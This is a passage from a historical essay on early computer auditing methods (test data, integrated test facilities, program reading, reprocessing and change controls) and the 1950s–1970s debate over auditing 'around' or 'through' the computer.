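| Fictitious records in a separate file | Separately | The auditor can reuse the records | Provides no evidence about the live file |

Davis thought only an expert in computer methods should run tests against real, current records, because doing so was so dangerous. Even an expert risked being blamed for anything else that went wrong during the run. Less experienced auditors, and anyone testing a program for the first time, were better off with a separate run.

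For a separate run, an auditor had to either copy real records or invent them. Copies could reveal defects in the real file, such as missing data, that invented records would not contain. A set of invented records could be very small, and one company used 24 to model a file of 20,000 employees. The company needed a reason other than random sampling to think 24 were enough, because finding no errors in 24 randomly chosen records would have shown only that the error rate was probably below about 12.5% (3/24).

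### One case per type

Davis's premise that one transaction of each type is enough supplies such a reason. It combines two assumptions:

1. The same program, given the same transaction and the same records, always produces the same result.
2. The auditor has divided the transactions into types in a way that matches how the program treats them.

The first assumption was fairly safe for the programs that auditors tested, because a program repeats the same instructions each time, whereas a clerk who calculates overtime correctly on Monday may make a mistake on Friday. If a program correctly calculates one hourly employee's pay for a 44-hour week, and uses the same instructions for every other hourly employee, it will calculate their pay for a 44-hour week correctly too.

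The second assumption depends on what the auditor knows. If the program has separate instructions for the night shift, entering a day worker's 44 hours will not test them. The auditor might learn about the night-shift rule from the system's flowcharts and written descriptions, but only if the company had included it.

### From 32 combinations to six tests

Davis illustrated the saving with a punched card that changes an employee's hourly pay. The card contains the employee's name, the old and new rates, the old and new pay codes, and the date of the change. Davis counted five conditions that the program checks, each with two possible answers, so there are 32 combinations.

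Six test cards are enough if the program asks its questions in a fixed order and stops at the first error:

| New rate over $10? | Old rate matches the file? | New rate differs from the old? | Name matches the file? | Date valid? | Result | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | – | Reject | 16 |
| No | No | – | – | – | Reject | 8 |
| No | Yes | No | – | – | Reject | 4 |
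| No | Yes | Yes | No | – | Reject | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Reject | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept | 1 |

A dash means that the program never reaches the question. If the new rate is $12, the program rejects the card without checking the other four answers, so one card stands for all 16 combinations of them. The last column adds up to 32, the total number of combinations. With n questions in such a chain, the auditor needs n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ, or 11 instead of 1,024 for ten questions.

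Davis's version of this table seems to contain a misprint that shows why auditors should work out the expected answers before running a test. It reverses the question about the old rate, so a program that followed it would reject every correct card. An auditor who had written "accept" beside even one correct card would notice the mistake when the program rejected it.

The reduction from 32 to six works only if the auditor is right about the order of the questions. Suppose the program stops when the new rate is over $10, but otherwise goes through all four remaining questions before producing a result. It then has one situation for a rate over $10 and 16 for the possible answers to the other questions, or 17 in all. The six cards would still test each check separately, but they would not show what happens when a card contains two errors.

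A simple programming mistake could make that difference important. Suppose the program keeps a marker that starts at "accept", and each failed check should set it to "reject". The programmer mistakenly writes an instruction that reverses the marker instead. A wrong name switches it to "reject", and an invalid date then switches it back to "accept". The program would pay the new rate on a card with both errors but still pass all six tests, because none of the six cards needs to contain more than one error. The other 26 combinations all contain two or more.

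Running all 32 combinations would catch this mistake but could still miss an undocumented special case. If a programmer had added an instruction to skip the $10 check for his own employee number, the program would still handle every combination correctly for any other employee. The auditor's list of questions does not include whether the employee is the programmer, so the auditor has no reason to test for it.

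An auditor can leave even a documented check off the list of conditions to test. Davis wrote that the program checks both the old pay code and the old pay rate, but he counted the two as one condition and tested it with a wrong rate. A program that had stopped checking pay codes would still pass all six tests. The auditor would need a seventh card, with a wrong pay code, to detect the fault.

Touche Ross objected that auditors design their tests around the documented controls, but "what will go wrong is what is not expected". The firm still thought test data excellent when few kinds of transactions were possible. In complex systems, it warned, auditors would struggle to anticipate every condition and might have to spend time finding mistakes in their own test data.

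One response was to have a computer write the tests. Touche Ross described test data generators, programs that fill a record's fields with fixed values, random values or values from a chosen range, and can create deliberate errors. The generators saved work and could produce cases an auditor would not have thought of, but they were much less likely to find the programmer's special case. If employee numbers ran from 1 to 10,000 and the generator produced 1,000 cards with random numbers, there would be only about a 10% chance that the programmer's number appeared, and the card would also need a new rate over $10. The auditor would still have to work out the correct result for every card.

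### A test at a plant with 11,600 employees

Davis reported a full test of a labor recording and payroll system at a major plant of a large manufacturer. Automatic recorders in the shops had replaced timekeepers and handwritten time cards for 11,600 employees. On arriving at work, an employee put a plastic badge into a recorder and pressed keys. To start a job, the employee inserted the badge again, along with a punched card that identified the job. The computer compared these entries with its employee file. Within an hour of the shift's start, it printed a report of absences, late arrivals and other exceptions for the foremen to approve.

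The auditors traced some real transactions from beginning to end, but they emphasized invented ones more because a few of these could test many parts of the system. They first studied the flowcharts and the descriptions of the program's controls, and asked the staff responsible about the system's checks. They then added fictitious employees to the live master file and made badges for them.

The auditors designed 42 transactions for the attendance and job records. One fictitious employee clocked in on time and worked a normal shift, and another started a job without clocking in. Others were absent, arrived late but within the three-minute grace period, left early and came back, or turned up for the wrong shift. The auditors entered these transactions at the recorders in two shops during normal working hours, on both day and night shifts.

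The data processing supervisors knew the general nature of the test but not the particular transactions. The foremen knew nothing about it until they questioned some of the test entries on their attendance reports. Their questions showed that at least some foremen read the reports. The auditors followed every transaction through to the reports printed that day and the next, and found that the system had handled all but two correctly.

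One discrepancy came from the cards that employees used when leaving early. The company had changed the card's format but had not collected all the old cards from the rack in the shop. When someone used an old card, the computer rejected a valid transaction. The auditors might have missed this if they had typed their test data in the computer room using the new format. By entering the transactions in the shop, they tested the cards and the recorders as well as the program.

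The other discrepancy was a programming error. If the next-to-last employee on the file had an exception, the program failed to process the last employee. The auditors triggered the error by chance, because their fictitious employees were at the end of the file and the next-to-last one had an exception. They needed further tests on another day to find the reasons for the two discrepancies.

The auditors tested the payroll programs with another 196 transactions, many of them taken from the company's own tests. In these, a former employee asked for a wage advance, someone charged working hours while on vacation, and another employee received a raise above the program's limit. Another case tested the social security cut-off with a fictitious employee who had already reached the limit before the program processed the latest hours.

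Davis called the payroll results "highly satisfactory", though the auditors recommended additional checks on incoming data and found that some of the documentation and some of the company's own test data were out of date. They also compared a random selection of real employee records with the evidence for pay rates, tax exemptions and deductions, because the fictitious employees could not show whether the company had entered the wrong pay rate for a real employee.

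### The last employee on the file

The error at the end of the file is consistent with the assumption that a program gives the same result every time. If the auditors had rerun the same transactions against the same file, the program would have skipped the same employee again. But the error undermines the auditors' division of transactions into types. One type was an employee who clocks in on time and works a normal shift. The program could process that employee correctly in the middle of the file and skip the same employee at the end, depending on what the previous employee had done.

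Even if an auditor defined the types more narrowly, so that each took account of the preceding transaction, the list would never be complete, because other errors might depend on the transaction before last or on the date. Taking account of the preceding transaction alone would require 1,764 pairs, since each of the 42 attendance transactions could follow any of the 42. Testing every pair both at the end of the file and elsewhere would double that number.

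Random sampling would do even worse in this case. If the next-to-last employee had an exception on 5% of working days, the program would skip one employee out of 11,600 on one day in 20, or about four in every million daily attendance records. An auditor would have to check about 700,000 records for a 95% chance of finding an example. The skipped employee would probably complain first. No one could have complained during the test, however, because the fictitious records had taken the last place on the file and no real employee was there to be skipped.

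Knowing how programs tend to fail is more useful here than a longer list of combinations. Davis explained that the last record is unusual because the program has to process the employee and also carry out its instructions for ending the file and the job. He thought many systems might contain similar errors. An auditor who knew this could put an exception just before the end of the file, which would take only one extra pair of records.

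Davis concluded that tests like these would not necessarily find such an error, because they cannot include every possible condition. The 42 transactions gave good evidence about the rules the auditors chose to test, and they found one error outside those rules by luck.

### Test records in the live system

The plant's auditors had put fictitious employees in the live file and run their tests during regular processing. An integrated test facility keeps such records in the system so auditors can reuse them. The Bell System, the American telephone group, had a "mini-company" of this kind, and Touche Ross used the same name for the technique in general. The fictitious records could represent a single employee or a whole division.

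The wholesaler's auditor, for example, could keep a fictitious customer on file with a balance of $500 and a credit limit of $1,000. On a normal working day, the auditor submits a $600 order on the company's usual form. The order would raise the balance to $1,100, which is over the limit, so the program should send the invoice to the credit department and leave the balance at $500. The order goes through the same steps as any other, and the clerks who handle it need not know it is a test.

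According to Touche Ross, this test costs little because auditors run their transactions with the company's regular input. Auditors also need less technical training because they can fill in the company's normal documents instead of working out how to write records in the computer's format. Above all, they test the system as it is currently running. They can repeat the test during the year, whereas a separate run covers only one occasion.

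Lainhart and Snyder, the GAO auditors, developed a version they called the "simultaneous-parallel approach" to test both the internal controls and the performance of an entire computerized system.

Mixing real and invented records also creates problems. Suppose the fictitious customer orders $200 of goods and the program accepts the order. On the disk system described earlier, the computer raises the customer's balance to $700 and reduces the stock figure, although no goods should leave the warehouse. It may punch a card to reorder an item that is not running low. The company's sales figure is $200 too high. Someone has to stop the shipment and correct the records, and a mistake could damage the live files.

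Davis warned that computer staff might also use the fictitious records to commit fraud. A clerk could, for instance, have real goods sent to the fictitious customer and hope that anyone who noticed the unpaid balance would assume it was part of the audit.

Touche Ross described two ways to keep test amounts out of the company's accounts. Accountants can reverse the amounts with journal entries, which adds work after every test. Or programmers can change the program to leave the fictitious customer out of the totals, but this can be expensive and requires the program to identify which transactions are tests.

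Once a program distinguishes test transactions from real ones, it may treat them differently in other ways. Touche Ross warned that the program logic under test might not be identical to the logic that processes live data. A programmer could cause the difference by accident, by correcting the instructions for one group of customers and forgetting the other, or a dishonest programmer could create it on purpose. The program could then run the credit check on every order from the fictitious customer but skip it for a real one, and the auditor would have no sign of this.

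## Could auditors trust a program they had read or tested?

An auditor who suspects that a program treats test records differently from real ones can read the program and look for the instruction that separates them. Reading can also reveal rules that the system's description leaves out, which an auditor who only runs tests has no reason to check for. But reading helps only if the auditor can understand the program and the company is running the version the auditor read.

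### What there was to read

Programmers in the 1960s usually wrote in a symbolic language, and the computer translated their work into the numeric instructions that the machine carries out. The programmer's version is the source program, and the translation is the object program. The translation run also printed a program listing, which sets out the instructions in order. In COBOL, a business language that resembles English, the wholesaler's credit check might take one line:

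`IF NEW-BALANCE IS GREATER THAN CREDIT-LIMIT GO TO HOLD-ORDER.`

An auditor can tell from this line that an order bringing the balance exactly to the limit will go through. An auditor using test data would need to think of that case and include it.

Diagrams helped auditors understand the listing. A system flowchart shows the inputs, computer runs and outputs of a whole application, such as payroll. A program flowchart, or block diagram, shows the logic inside one run, with a branch wherever the program can take either of two paths. Davis recommended that companies keep both flowcharts in a manual for each run, together with the listing, the test data and a record of changes.

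The manual could easily stop matching the program. After a small change, companies usually filed a change record and left the flowchart as it was, so the reader had to read the two together. Programmers also made small corrections, or patches, directly in the numeric code. They had difficulty understanding each other's patches, and Davis suggested that a company might allow only three or so before someone had to correct the source program and translate it again. Some programs altered their own instructions as they ran, which made them extremely hard to follow on paper.

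Sometimes no readable version of a program existed. One insurance company employed a very competent programmer but did not make him document his work. Shortly after he left, the state insurance authority asked for the formulas behind the agents' commissions. The computer had been calculating the commissions for several years, but nobody at the company knew the formulas. A consultant spent three months working them out from the object program.

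### How an auditor read a program

In *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* (1982), edited by Hannan, Michael Sobol described how an auditor reads a program. Because reading takes so long, the auditor first picks programs that handle important data, run daily or weekly, and are not about to be replaced. The auditor then notes which files each program reads and writes, and goes through the listing line by line. A cross-reference listing shows the line numbers where each item appears, so the auditor can also follow one item, such as overtime pay, through the program.

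Sobol gave an example of an error this can reveal. Under the specification, a program should accept only two codes for sex, 1 for male and 2 for female. The programmer writes an instruction that sends records with code 1 to the steps for men and lets all others continue to the steps for women. A record with code 3, or with no code, is therefore processed as a woman's. The auditor can find the error by comparing the instruction with the specification, though a test record with an invalid code would also expose it.

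Auditors could also combine reading with testing. "Mapping" software recorded which instructions a program carried out during a run, so an auditor could run test data and then read the instructions the program had not carried out. If a programmer had exempted his own employee number from the $10 limit on hourly pay, and the exemption had its own instructions, they would probably be among the unused ones, because none of the auditor's test cards had his number on it.

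Sobol warned that the auditor must know the programming language thoroughly and that management must accept how much time and skilled staff the work requires. He and Earl both wrote after the main dispute. Earl's *Program Review* (1980) described the technique as only then becoming accepted. Earl thought internal auditors were relatively well placed to use it.

### A sales-tax table that stopped at 3%

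Some auditors were reading programs much earlier. Petruzzelli (1966), in *Auditing and EDP*, described a fault that his firm, Haskins & Sells, found this way. As far as a client's computer staff could tell, its billing program was working well. When the auditors examined the program that calculated and printed the invoices, they noticed that its table of sales-tax rates ended at 3%. The company had therefore charged too little tax on every invoice in states with a higher rate. It corrected the program but did not ask its customers for the difference.

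Recomputing a sample of invoices would very probably have found the same fault. On a $200 sale in a state with a 4% rate, the tax should be $8. If the program applied the highest rate in its table, 3%, it charged $6. One such invoice would expose the error if the auditor took the rate from state law rather than the client's table. A random sample of 60 would be likely to miss the error only if very few invoices went to higher-tax states. Picking one invoice from each state would ensure that the sample included those states.

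Reading the program showed immediately that the error affected every invoice with a rate above 3%, whereas an auditor who had found one wrong invoice would still have had to find out whether it was an isolated mistake. But the reader needed the same outside knowledge as the person recomputing invoices, because a table that ends at 3% looks wrong only to someone who knows that some states charge more.

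Petruzzelli also described a second client, where the auditors found a problem without reading a program. The company had moved its customer accounts from ledger cards to magnetic tape. It was behind schedule, so it tested the new system only on the accounts from one state, and not thoroughly. It then put the whole file into operation without comparing the total of the individual balances with the total in the general ledger. The auditors compared them and found a difference of a quarter of a million dollars.

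### Test orders at Firth Sterling

In *Utilizing the Computer in Auditing*, Porter and DiMario (1963) described the work needed to examine a complete system. Their client, Firth Sterling, was a specialty steel manufacturer in Pittsburgh with sales of about $35 million a year. In July 1963 it began moving its orders, invoices and customer accounts from punched-card machines to an IBM 1401 computer. Branches sent their orders to Pittsburgh by teletypewriter. The computer checked each order and added the valid ones to a file of open orders.

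The auditors studied the manuals, flowcharts and block diagrams, and then designed test orders to send through the system:

| Test order | What the auditors wanted to know |
|---|---|
| A valid order for shipment as soon as possible | Does it appear in the register of orders entered? |
| A valid order, with a change of quantity the next day | Does the open-order file show the new quantity? |
| Orders with contradictory details, a wrong discount, a wrong price or too long an order number | How does the system handle them? |
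| A valid order whose shipping copy the auditors destroy | Does anyone notice that the order is still open? |

The last order tested the staff more than the program. The auditors also planned to run their own program on one day's open orders to list exceptions, such as wrong discounts and stock items still unshipped after 15 days. They would then ask the company to explain each one.

The documents were hard to read. The company had written a description of order entry but not of the other processing. The block diagrams were long and mixed conventional symbols with those of the programming language, so usually only the programmer who had drawn them could fully understand them. The programmers had little time to explain because they were under pressure to get the new system working. They also changed the programs often, so the auditors had to keep amending their own description of the system.

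The work took about 530 hours, and the fee was $10,500. Evaluating the controls and designing tests took 230 of those hours and cost roughly $4,600, at the average rate of about $20 an hour. The other 300 hours were spent on audit software for checking the customer accounts at year end. Porter and DiMario expected that much of the work would not recur in later years and that some of it would save time on manual checks.

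Firth Sterling was a hard case because the auditors arrived in the middle of the conversion. A settled system would have had fewer changes and perhaps better documents. But Porter and DiMario thought auditors would often find clients mid-conversion, since many companies were converting and each conversion took a long time.

### One copy on one day

Suppose an auditor manages to read the wholesaler's program in December, runs test data through it, and finds nothing wrong. The audit opinion covers the whole year's sales, so the auditor needs to know that the computer was running this program in December and had been running it unchanged since January.

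Auditors cannot establish what a machine runs by reading source code alone. The auditor reads the source program, but the machine runs the object program, and a patch can change the object program while leaving the source untouched. The National Bureau of Standards workshop report *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security* (1977) called patching a major cause of lost program integrity, defining integrity partly as a program doing its job correctly and doing nothing else. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained that someone could rig the program that translates source code into object code so that it inserts a hidden instruction that appears in no source code, including the translator's own.

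Test data avoids this difficulty because it goes through the object program itself, but it provides no evidence about the months before the test. Davis wrote that an auditor could draw conclusions from it "if and only if" the program tested was the one the company had used. To establish this, he wrote, the auditor could control the processing, repeat the tests during the year, or rely on the client's controls over program changes.

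### Controlling the run

Davis illustrated controlled processing with the insurance company that printed only its total of unearned premiums. Suppose a customer pays $120 on October 1 for a year's insurance. By December 31 the company has provided three months of cover and earned $30. The other $90 is unearned, and the company reports it as a liability. The program calculates the unearned amount for each policy and adds up the results.

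The auditors proceeded in three steps:

1. They used test data to check that the program calculated unearned premiums correctly.
2. They asked the company for a duplicate of the tested program and kept it.
3. At year end, they had the company calculate the balance-sheet figure with their duplicate, and they controlled the run.

The balance sheet needs only the unearned premiums on December 31, and the auditors knew which program had produced them, so the version the company had used in June no longer mattered to this figure. They still had to check the policy file separately.

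The same method can cover the year's income. Premiums earned equal the unearned premiums at the start of the year, plus the premiums written during it, minus the unearned premiums at the end. If the company starts with $4.0 million, writes $10.0 million and ends with $4.5 million, it earned $9.5 million. An error in June's unearned premiums would shift income between June and July but leave the annual figure unchanged. Two controlled runs a year apart would therefore be enough for this part of the calculation.

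Payroll is harder, because the year's expense is the sum of 52 weekly runs. An auditor who controls the last run learns nothing about the other 51. Davis described controlled reprocessing for cases like this. The auditor obtains real transactions from earlier in the year, reruns them on a tested copy of the program, and compares the results with the company's own. If the results agree, the company's program handled those transactions as the tested copy did.

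The auditor has to test the copy of the program as well as compare the results, as Bennett's patch at the Minneapolis bank shows. If an auditor had rerun the overdraft report with a clean copy on a day when Bennett was overdrawn, the new report would have listed one more name than the bank's. But the reports would have matched if the auditor's copy had also contained the patch.

An auditor who reruns a full week's payroll checks every paycheck from that week, so the risk is choosing the wrong weeks. If a dishonest programmer alters the payroll program for 13 of the year's 52 weeks, an auditor who reruns four weeks chosen at random will miss all 13 about 30% of the time. If the alteration lasts only three weeks, the auditor will miss it about 78% of the time.

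The auditor also needs the old files. Firth Sterling kept its customer-account tapes for only three days before reusing them, so an auditor would have had to ask for copies in advance. The program may also have changed. If a company updates its payroll program for new tax rates in July, rerunning March's payroll on the December version will produce differences even if there was no fraud or error. The auditor has to know about the change and obtain the earlier version.

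Davis considered reprocessing very effective "from a logical standpoint". But it was difficult to carry out and required considerable knowledge of computers, so outside auditors often preferred other methods.

### Testing again during the year

Repeated tests were easier to understand but seldom practical for an outside auditor. Davis thought they might suit an on-line system the auditor could reach from a remote terminal. An integrated test facility would help too.

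Four tests in a year show only how the program behaved on four days. Someone who knew the dates could put the approved version back beforehand, so surprise mattered more than the number of tests. Internal auditors could arrange surprise tests more easily because they worked for the company. Davis allowed outside auditors to do less independent testing if they were satisfied with the internal auditors' work.

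### Asking the librarian for the program

Auditors' remaining option was to rely on the client's controls over who could write, change, store and run programs. Auditors later called these general controls, and relying on them became the profession's standard answer.

In a company that followed Davis's advice, someone had to request each program change in writing, and a supervisor had to approve it. After the programmer made the change, the staff reran the old test data and compared the new output with the original. A log recorded what had changed and when. In a large installation, a librarian kept the program tapes, and the operators who ran them did not write programs or see the full program manuals. Someone independent reviewed the record of the operators' work.

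The auditors at the plant with 11,600 employees checked some of these arrangements before they tested the payroll programs. They first confirmed that the library was separate from the programming staff. They then asked the tape librarian for the programs without warning, so nobody had time to prepare a special copy for the audit. Finally, they traced the serial numbers on the reels to the library's records, which showed where the tapes had been and when people had used them.

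A surprise request is good evidence about the copy in the library, but weaker evidence about what happens in the machine room, where an operator might load something else or alter the program after loading it. Bennett inserted his patch while working as an operator, so the library copy may well have been clean. Davis suggested instead having the operator leave the program in the computer after a normal run, then putting the test data through it. He recommended this especially where programs changed often.

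Neither procedure reaches back to January. For that the auditor has to combine the test with several claims about the company:

| Claim | Evidence | Whom or what the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The copy tested in December works correctly | Test data or reading | The program |
| The operators used the library's copy all year | Library records and machine logs | The librarian, the operators and the people who check the logs |
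| Nobody changed the program without approval | Separate jobs and signed change requests | The programmers and their supervisors |
| The log contains every approved change and its date | The change log | The people who keep the log |

The test or reading in December is the only evidence about the code itself. Extending its result to the rest of the year means relying on people having followed the rules. This appealed to auditors because they already knew how to inspect signatures and check who did which job, and because the same rules covered every program the company ran, every day of the year.

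In one of Davis's cases, an auditor had insisted that a client's payroll program check its own arithmetic by comparing total net pay with total gross pay less deductions. At the next audit, the first payroll the auditors examined still did not add up. The client's change record showed that the new check had taken effect only after that payroll, and the auditors were satisfied. Without the record, they might have had to extend their tests.

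Someone who gets around the rules may leave the records looking normal, so Davis required independent evidence that the controls had worked during the year, and said that surprise tests would usually provide it. The National Bureau of Standards workshop discussed a more drastic method. With senior management's agreement, an auditor would take a job among the programmers and try to commit an undetected fraud by altering a program such as payroll. The participants considered this effective but dangerous, and wanted it used only as a last resort, when managers had ignored repeated warnings. They also wanted the auditor to have a better than 90% chance of success, because a failed attempt would convince managers that nothing was wrong. A successful attempt would prove that the rules had a gap, but it would not show whether anyone else had used it.

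In 1968 few auditors treated these rules as central. The questionnaire in Davis's handbook grades each question by its importance to the audit, with an A for controls that might affect the auditor's evaluation. It asks whether someone approves each program change, whether the company records the date, and whether the staff test the revised program. None of the three received an A. The grades were only a guide, and they make sense for an auditor who compares documents with printouts. But an auditor who tests a program in December and wants to draw conclusions about March needs the answers to all three.

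## Who argued for each approach, and which did auditors use?

Few accountants defended one method for every kind of system. Those who thought the old tests were good enough usually meant for the computers companies already had, and some also wanted to test the program. Much of the disagreement was about how soon new systems would make the old tests inadequate, and how much auditors should learn in the meantime.

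### "Still valid" in 1956

Blank (1956), in *Electronics and the Internal Auditor*, concluded that existing auditing methods and standards were "still valid". Blank, a partner at Haskins & Sells, was speaking to internal auditors in San Diego and relied on recent case studies of medium and large computers. In each case, the company had moved an already highly mechanized accounting job to the new machine. The companies still kept source documents, journals, ledgers and detailed lists of transactions, so auditors faced only problems they had already met with punched-card systems.

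This argument depended on how companies designed their systems, and Blank described two designs that would weaken it. Under "integrated data processing", someone records a transaction once, and a tape of that entry supplies the data for every later use, so the intermediate records that an auditor would follow disappear. Under "management by exception", the computer prints only the items that need a decision, so a stock report might list the few items to reorder and omit the rest. Blank expected auditors to have to change their work extensively once such systems arrived, but he also expected companies to adopt them slowly, leaving auditors plenty of time to adapt.

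Even for the systems of 1956, he wanted auditors to do more than compare documents with printouts. They should find out how someone could alter a program, and test periodically that nobody had altered its controls, by fraud or accident. The machine should print every entry an operator made from the console. Auditors could also run test data, which would show at least that the machine was using the proper formula. If they then took charge of certain reports straight from the printer, they would not need to add them again by hand.

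Blank was less hopeful that auditors could judge the equipment. Computers had circuits that checked for errors, and he thought an auditor who did not understand these circuits probably could not form an opinion on whether the machine was reliable.

He was prepared to give up some of the paper record. He thought auditors would be satisfied if they could verify selected current items from the available documents and tapes, and do fewer tests of older items that were hard to reconstruct. They could also compare account totals from month to month and ask for more detail wherever a change looked unreasonable. That comparison would reveal a sudden error more easily than a steady one. For example, the billing program whose sales-tax table stopped at 3% charged too little every month, so once it had been running for a while, its totals would have shown no unusual change.

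In the 1957 edition of Montgomery's auditing textbook, auditors were expected to adapt their procedures to the new machines, and Holmes called on them in a 1962 textbook to examine the programming. Some firms soon described audits of this kind. In 1963, Porter and DiMario published their plan for test orders at Firth Sterling. In 1966, Petruzzelli described how auditors from Blank's own firm found the sales-tax error by reading a program.

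### Pressure to use the machine

Wayne Boutell thought the profession was responding too slowly to computers, and in the mid-1960s he criticized its official silence on them. His book *Auditing with the Computer* (1965) drew on case studies and a survey of practicing auditors. He saw a growing tension between making a computer system efficient and making it easy to control. The wholesaler's daily sales list is a simple example, because printing it takes machine time. Boutell wanted auditors to use computers in their own work and companies to build controls into their systems.

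The US Department of the Air Force's *Guide for auditing automatic data processing systems*, dated July 1, 1966, was a loose-leaf manual of about 170 pages on working "through the machine". Its catalogue number ends in 966, a form the government generally used for revised editions, so there may have been an earlier version. The manual came from the Air Force's Auditor General, whose staff worked inside the organization they audited, as a company's internal auditors do.

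The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had meanwhile hired the System Development Corporation, a California computer company, to study how computers affected accountants. In one of the resulting studies, Gopoian (1966), in *Computer Applications to Accounting Operations*, found "many different views" on how far an auditor had to use a computer to audit computerized accounts. Gopoian listed four approaches, starting with the one that required the least knowledge of computers:

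1. Follow the audit trail through printed listings.
2. Run test data with known answers through the client's programs.
3. Modify a client's program so that it helps with the audit.
4. Write a new program for the audit.

Gopoian thought each step down the list also made the auditor more independent of the client's system. But an auditor at the bottom of the list does not necessarily know the most about the client's program. Suppose an auditor writes a program that calculates a week's pay for all 1,000 employees and compares the results with the company's figures. If the company's program pays overtime at the ordinary rate, the two figures will differ for everyone who worked overtime, even though the auditor has neither read nor tested the company's program. Gopoian saw this as a way to check both what a system does and what the auditor thinks it should do. The comparison would not test a rule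 that affected nobody that week, such as the 80-hour limit.

Auditors outside the United States also had to decide what to examine. The subtitle of Thompson's British paper *Problems of Auditing Computing Data* (1960) separated "internal audit practice" from "external audit theory". According to *Fifty years of IT auditing*, a retrospective in the Dutch professional journal *Compact*, EDP auditing began with the "substantive audit", which tests the records themselves. This was closer to auditing around the computer, or to using audit software, than to testing programs.

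### Why the task force dropped both phrases

In March 1966 the American Institute's president, Robert Trueblood, appointed the task force that produced the 1968 handbook. Davis chaired it, and almost 100 people in accounting practice and industry commented on the text.

Davis and the other members rejected "around" and "through" as misleading, and wrote instead about auditing "without using the computer" and "using the computer".

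They also separated two decisions that the older phrases tended to combine: how to test the system (from printouts or with test data) and how to test the records (by hand or with audit software). Either way of testing the system can go with either way of testing the records. At the wholesaler, one auditor might test the credit check with made-up orders and then read a printed list of balances. Another might trace invoices to printouts by hand and then use audit software to add up the whole customer file. Both auditors are "using the computer", so the task force's own terms do not distinguish them very well either. Davis dealt with this problem by covering tests of the system and tests of the records in separate chapters.

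The task force favored neither method and advised auditors to compare the cost and effectiveness of each for the test they planned. Using the computer was generally unnecessary or uneconomical for simple systems and small files, but auditors were more likely to need it for advanced systems and large files.

This neutrality partly reflected how little experience auditors had with some of the methods. The members described the book as a starting point for "building a consensus of expert opinion". It was not an official position because the Institute's Council had not acted on it. The Institute did not issue a standard on the subject until 1974.

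The task force also said that auditors should be able to use either method, which was difficult in 1968 because relatively few had studied computers in their formal training. Davis thought that finding properly trained staff was perhaps the biggest difficulty for accounting firms. Many firms had one or more people specialize in computer audits. At other firms, auditors who were free to choose probably used the method they already knew.

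In 1972, William Perry thought the phrases themselves held auditors back. His complaint went further than the task force's, which was mainly that people might misunderstand what "around" let them leave out.

It is unclear who coined the phrases. In 1968, Davis described them as common in recent writing on auditing. Gopoian's 1966 list covers much of the same ground but uses neither phrase, and the Air Force's approach was called "through the machine". The wording may therefore have settled only in the later 1960s, after accountants had been discussing the methods for a decade.

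### What outside accountants reported in 1965

The Institute surveyed its members before it appointed the task force. Shaw and Connelly (1966) reported in *Computer Survey Results* that it mailed a questionnaire to 13,888 member firms in June 1965 and received 3,492 replies, or about 25%. The respondents were outside accountants, and most had small practices. More than half of the firms had three or fewer partners and accountants, and only 43 had more than 35.

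| Question | Firms that answered | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Has any client bought or leased a computer? | 3,336 | 35% |
| Do any staff take part in EDP engagements? | 3,461 | 40% |
| Are any staff or partners in EDP training? | 3,466 | 24% |
| Does the firm use a computer? | 3,431 | 7% |
| Do any full-time employees have programming assignments? | 2,886 | 6% |

The questionnaire had no question about how firms audited their clients' computers. The 40% figure for firms with staff on "EDP engagements" does not measure this either, because these engagements included work other than auditing a client's computer. Staff at 1,374 firms worked on them, but only 1,182 firms reported having a client with a computer. Another 156 did not answer the question about clients' computers. Even if all 156 had such clients, at least 36 firms must have been doing other EDP work. Some probably sent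 clients' bookkeeping to service bureaus, companies that processed data for a fee, since about a third of the firms used them.

The replies suggest why many accountants would have stayed with printouts. Over a third of the firms had a client with a computer, but few employed anyone to write programs, so few could easily have read one. Of the 2,004 firms that gave an opinion on the available EDP training, 53% were dissatisfied.

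Almost 400 respondents added comments, many of them about bookkeeping by punched tape. Those who mentioned audits tended to describe help with the records. One accountant used a service center to prepare confirmations for audits of financial institutions. One firm used punched-card machines to produce trial balances and payroll tests for its audit papers. Another respondent doubted that a small firm could learn enough about computers to serve clients properly, and planned to hire a national firm to install or review any system.

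Shaw and Connelly warned that the figures described only the firms that replied. The respondents resembled those in other Institute surveys in location, staff size and billings, but firms with an interest in computers may still have been more likely to return a questionnaire about them. If none of the firms that didn't reply had a client with a computer, the true share of firms with such a client would be 1,182 out of 13,888, or about 9%, instead of 35%.

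The survey also gave each firm equal weight, whatever its size. The 43 largest firms made up about 1% of the respondents, but they presumably audited far more than 1% of the companies that owned computers. Even a question about audit methods would have shown what the typical firm did, which could be quite different from how the typical computer audit was done.

### What internal auditors reported in 1972

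Cooch's 1972 survey of internal auditing, which Perry reported, gives better evidence on method. Among the 193 firms that had internal auditing and answered the question about technique, about 74% compared selected output by hand with the output they expected, and about 31% used test data. These percentages combine the survey's separate results for firms of different sizes.

The two figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of the firms, or about ten, used both methods. Even if every firm that used test data also compared output by hand, another 43%, or about 83 firms, compared output by hand without using test data. If the 193 firms were a random sample, the sampling error on each figure would be only six or seven percentage points, far too little to change which method was more common.

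The percentages do not measure how often or how thoroughly a firm used each method. A firm that compared output by hand may have reviewed the computer department's controls carefully, as Davis recommended, or only matched a few invoices to a printout. A firm that used test data may have tested all its important programs or only one.

Outside auditors might have given different answers, because internal auditors were better placed to test programs. Blank had pointed out in 1956 that an internal auditor deals with one system and one set of machines and can get to know them. If only about three in ten of these firms used test data, the share was probably lower among the small accounting practices that dominated the Institute's survey. The usual practice of the large accounting firms is harder to determine. Touche Ross and Haskins & Sells both published accounts of testing or reading clients'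 programs, but firms are more likely to write about their most advanced audits than their ordinary ones.

Internal auditors may have had little encouragement to use their advantages. In 1977 EDP Analyzer reported that senior executives tended to leave computer systems to the data processing managers, who cared more about making applications work and running the computer center efficiently than about controls. That same year, Lainhart and Snyder called auditing around the computer probably the most widely used approach.

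## What settled the dispute?

Over the 1970s, American standards began requiring auditors to study the controls in a client's computer system but left them free to choose their tests. Neither method had replaced the other, as internal auditors were still working around the computer in 1977. Several developments could have led to these standards.

### Systems that printed less

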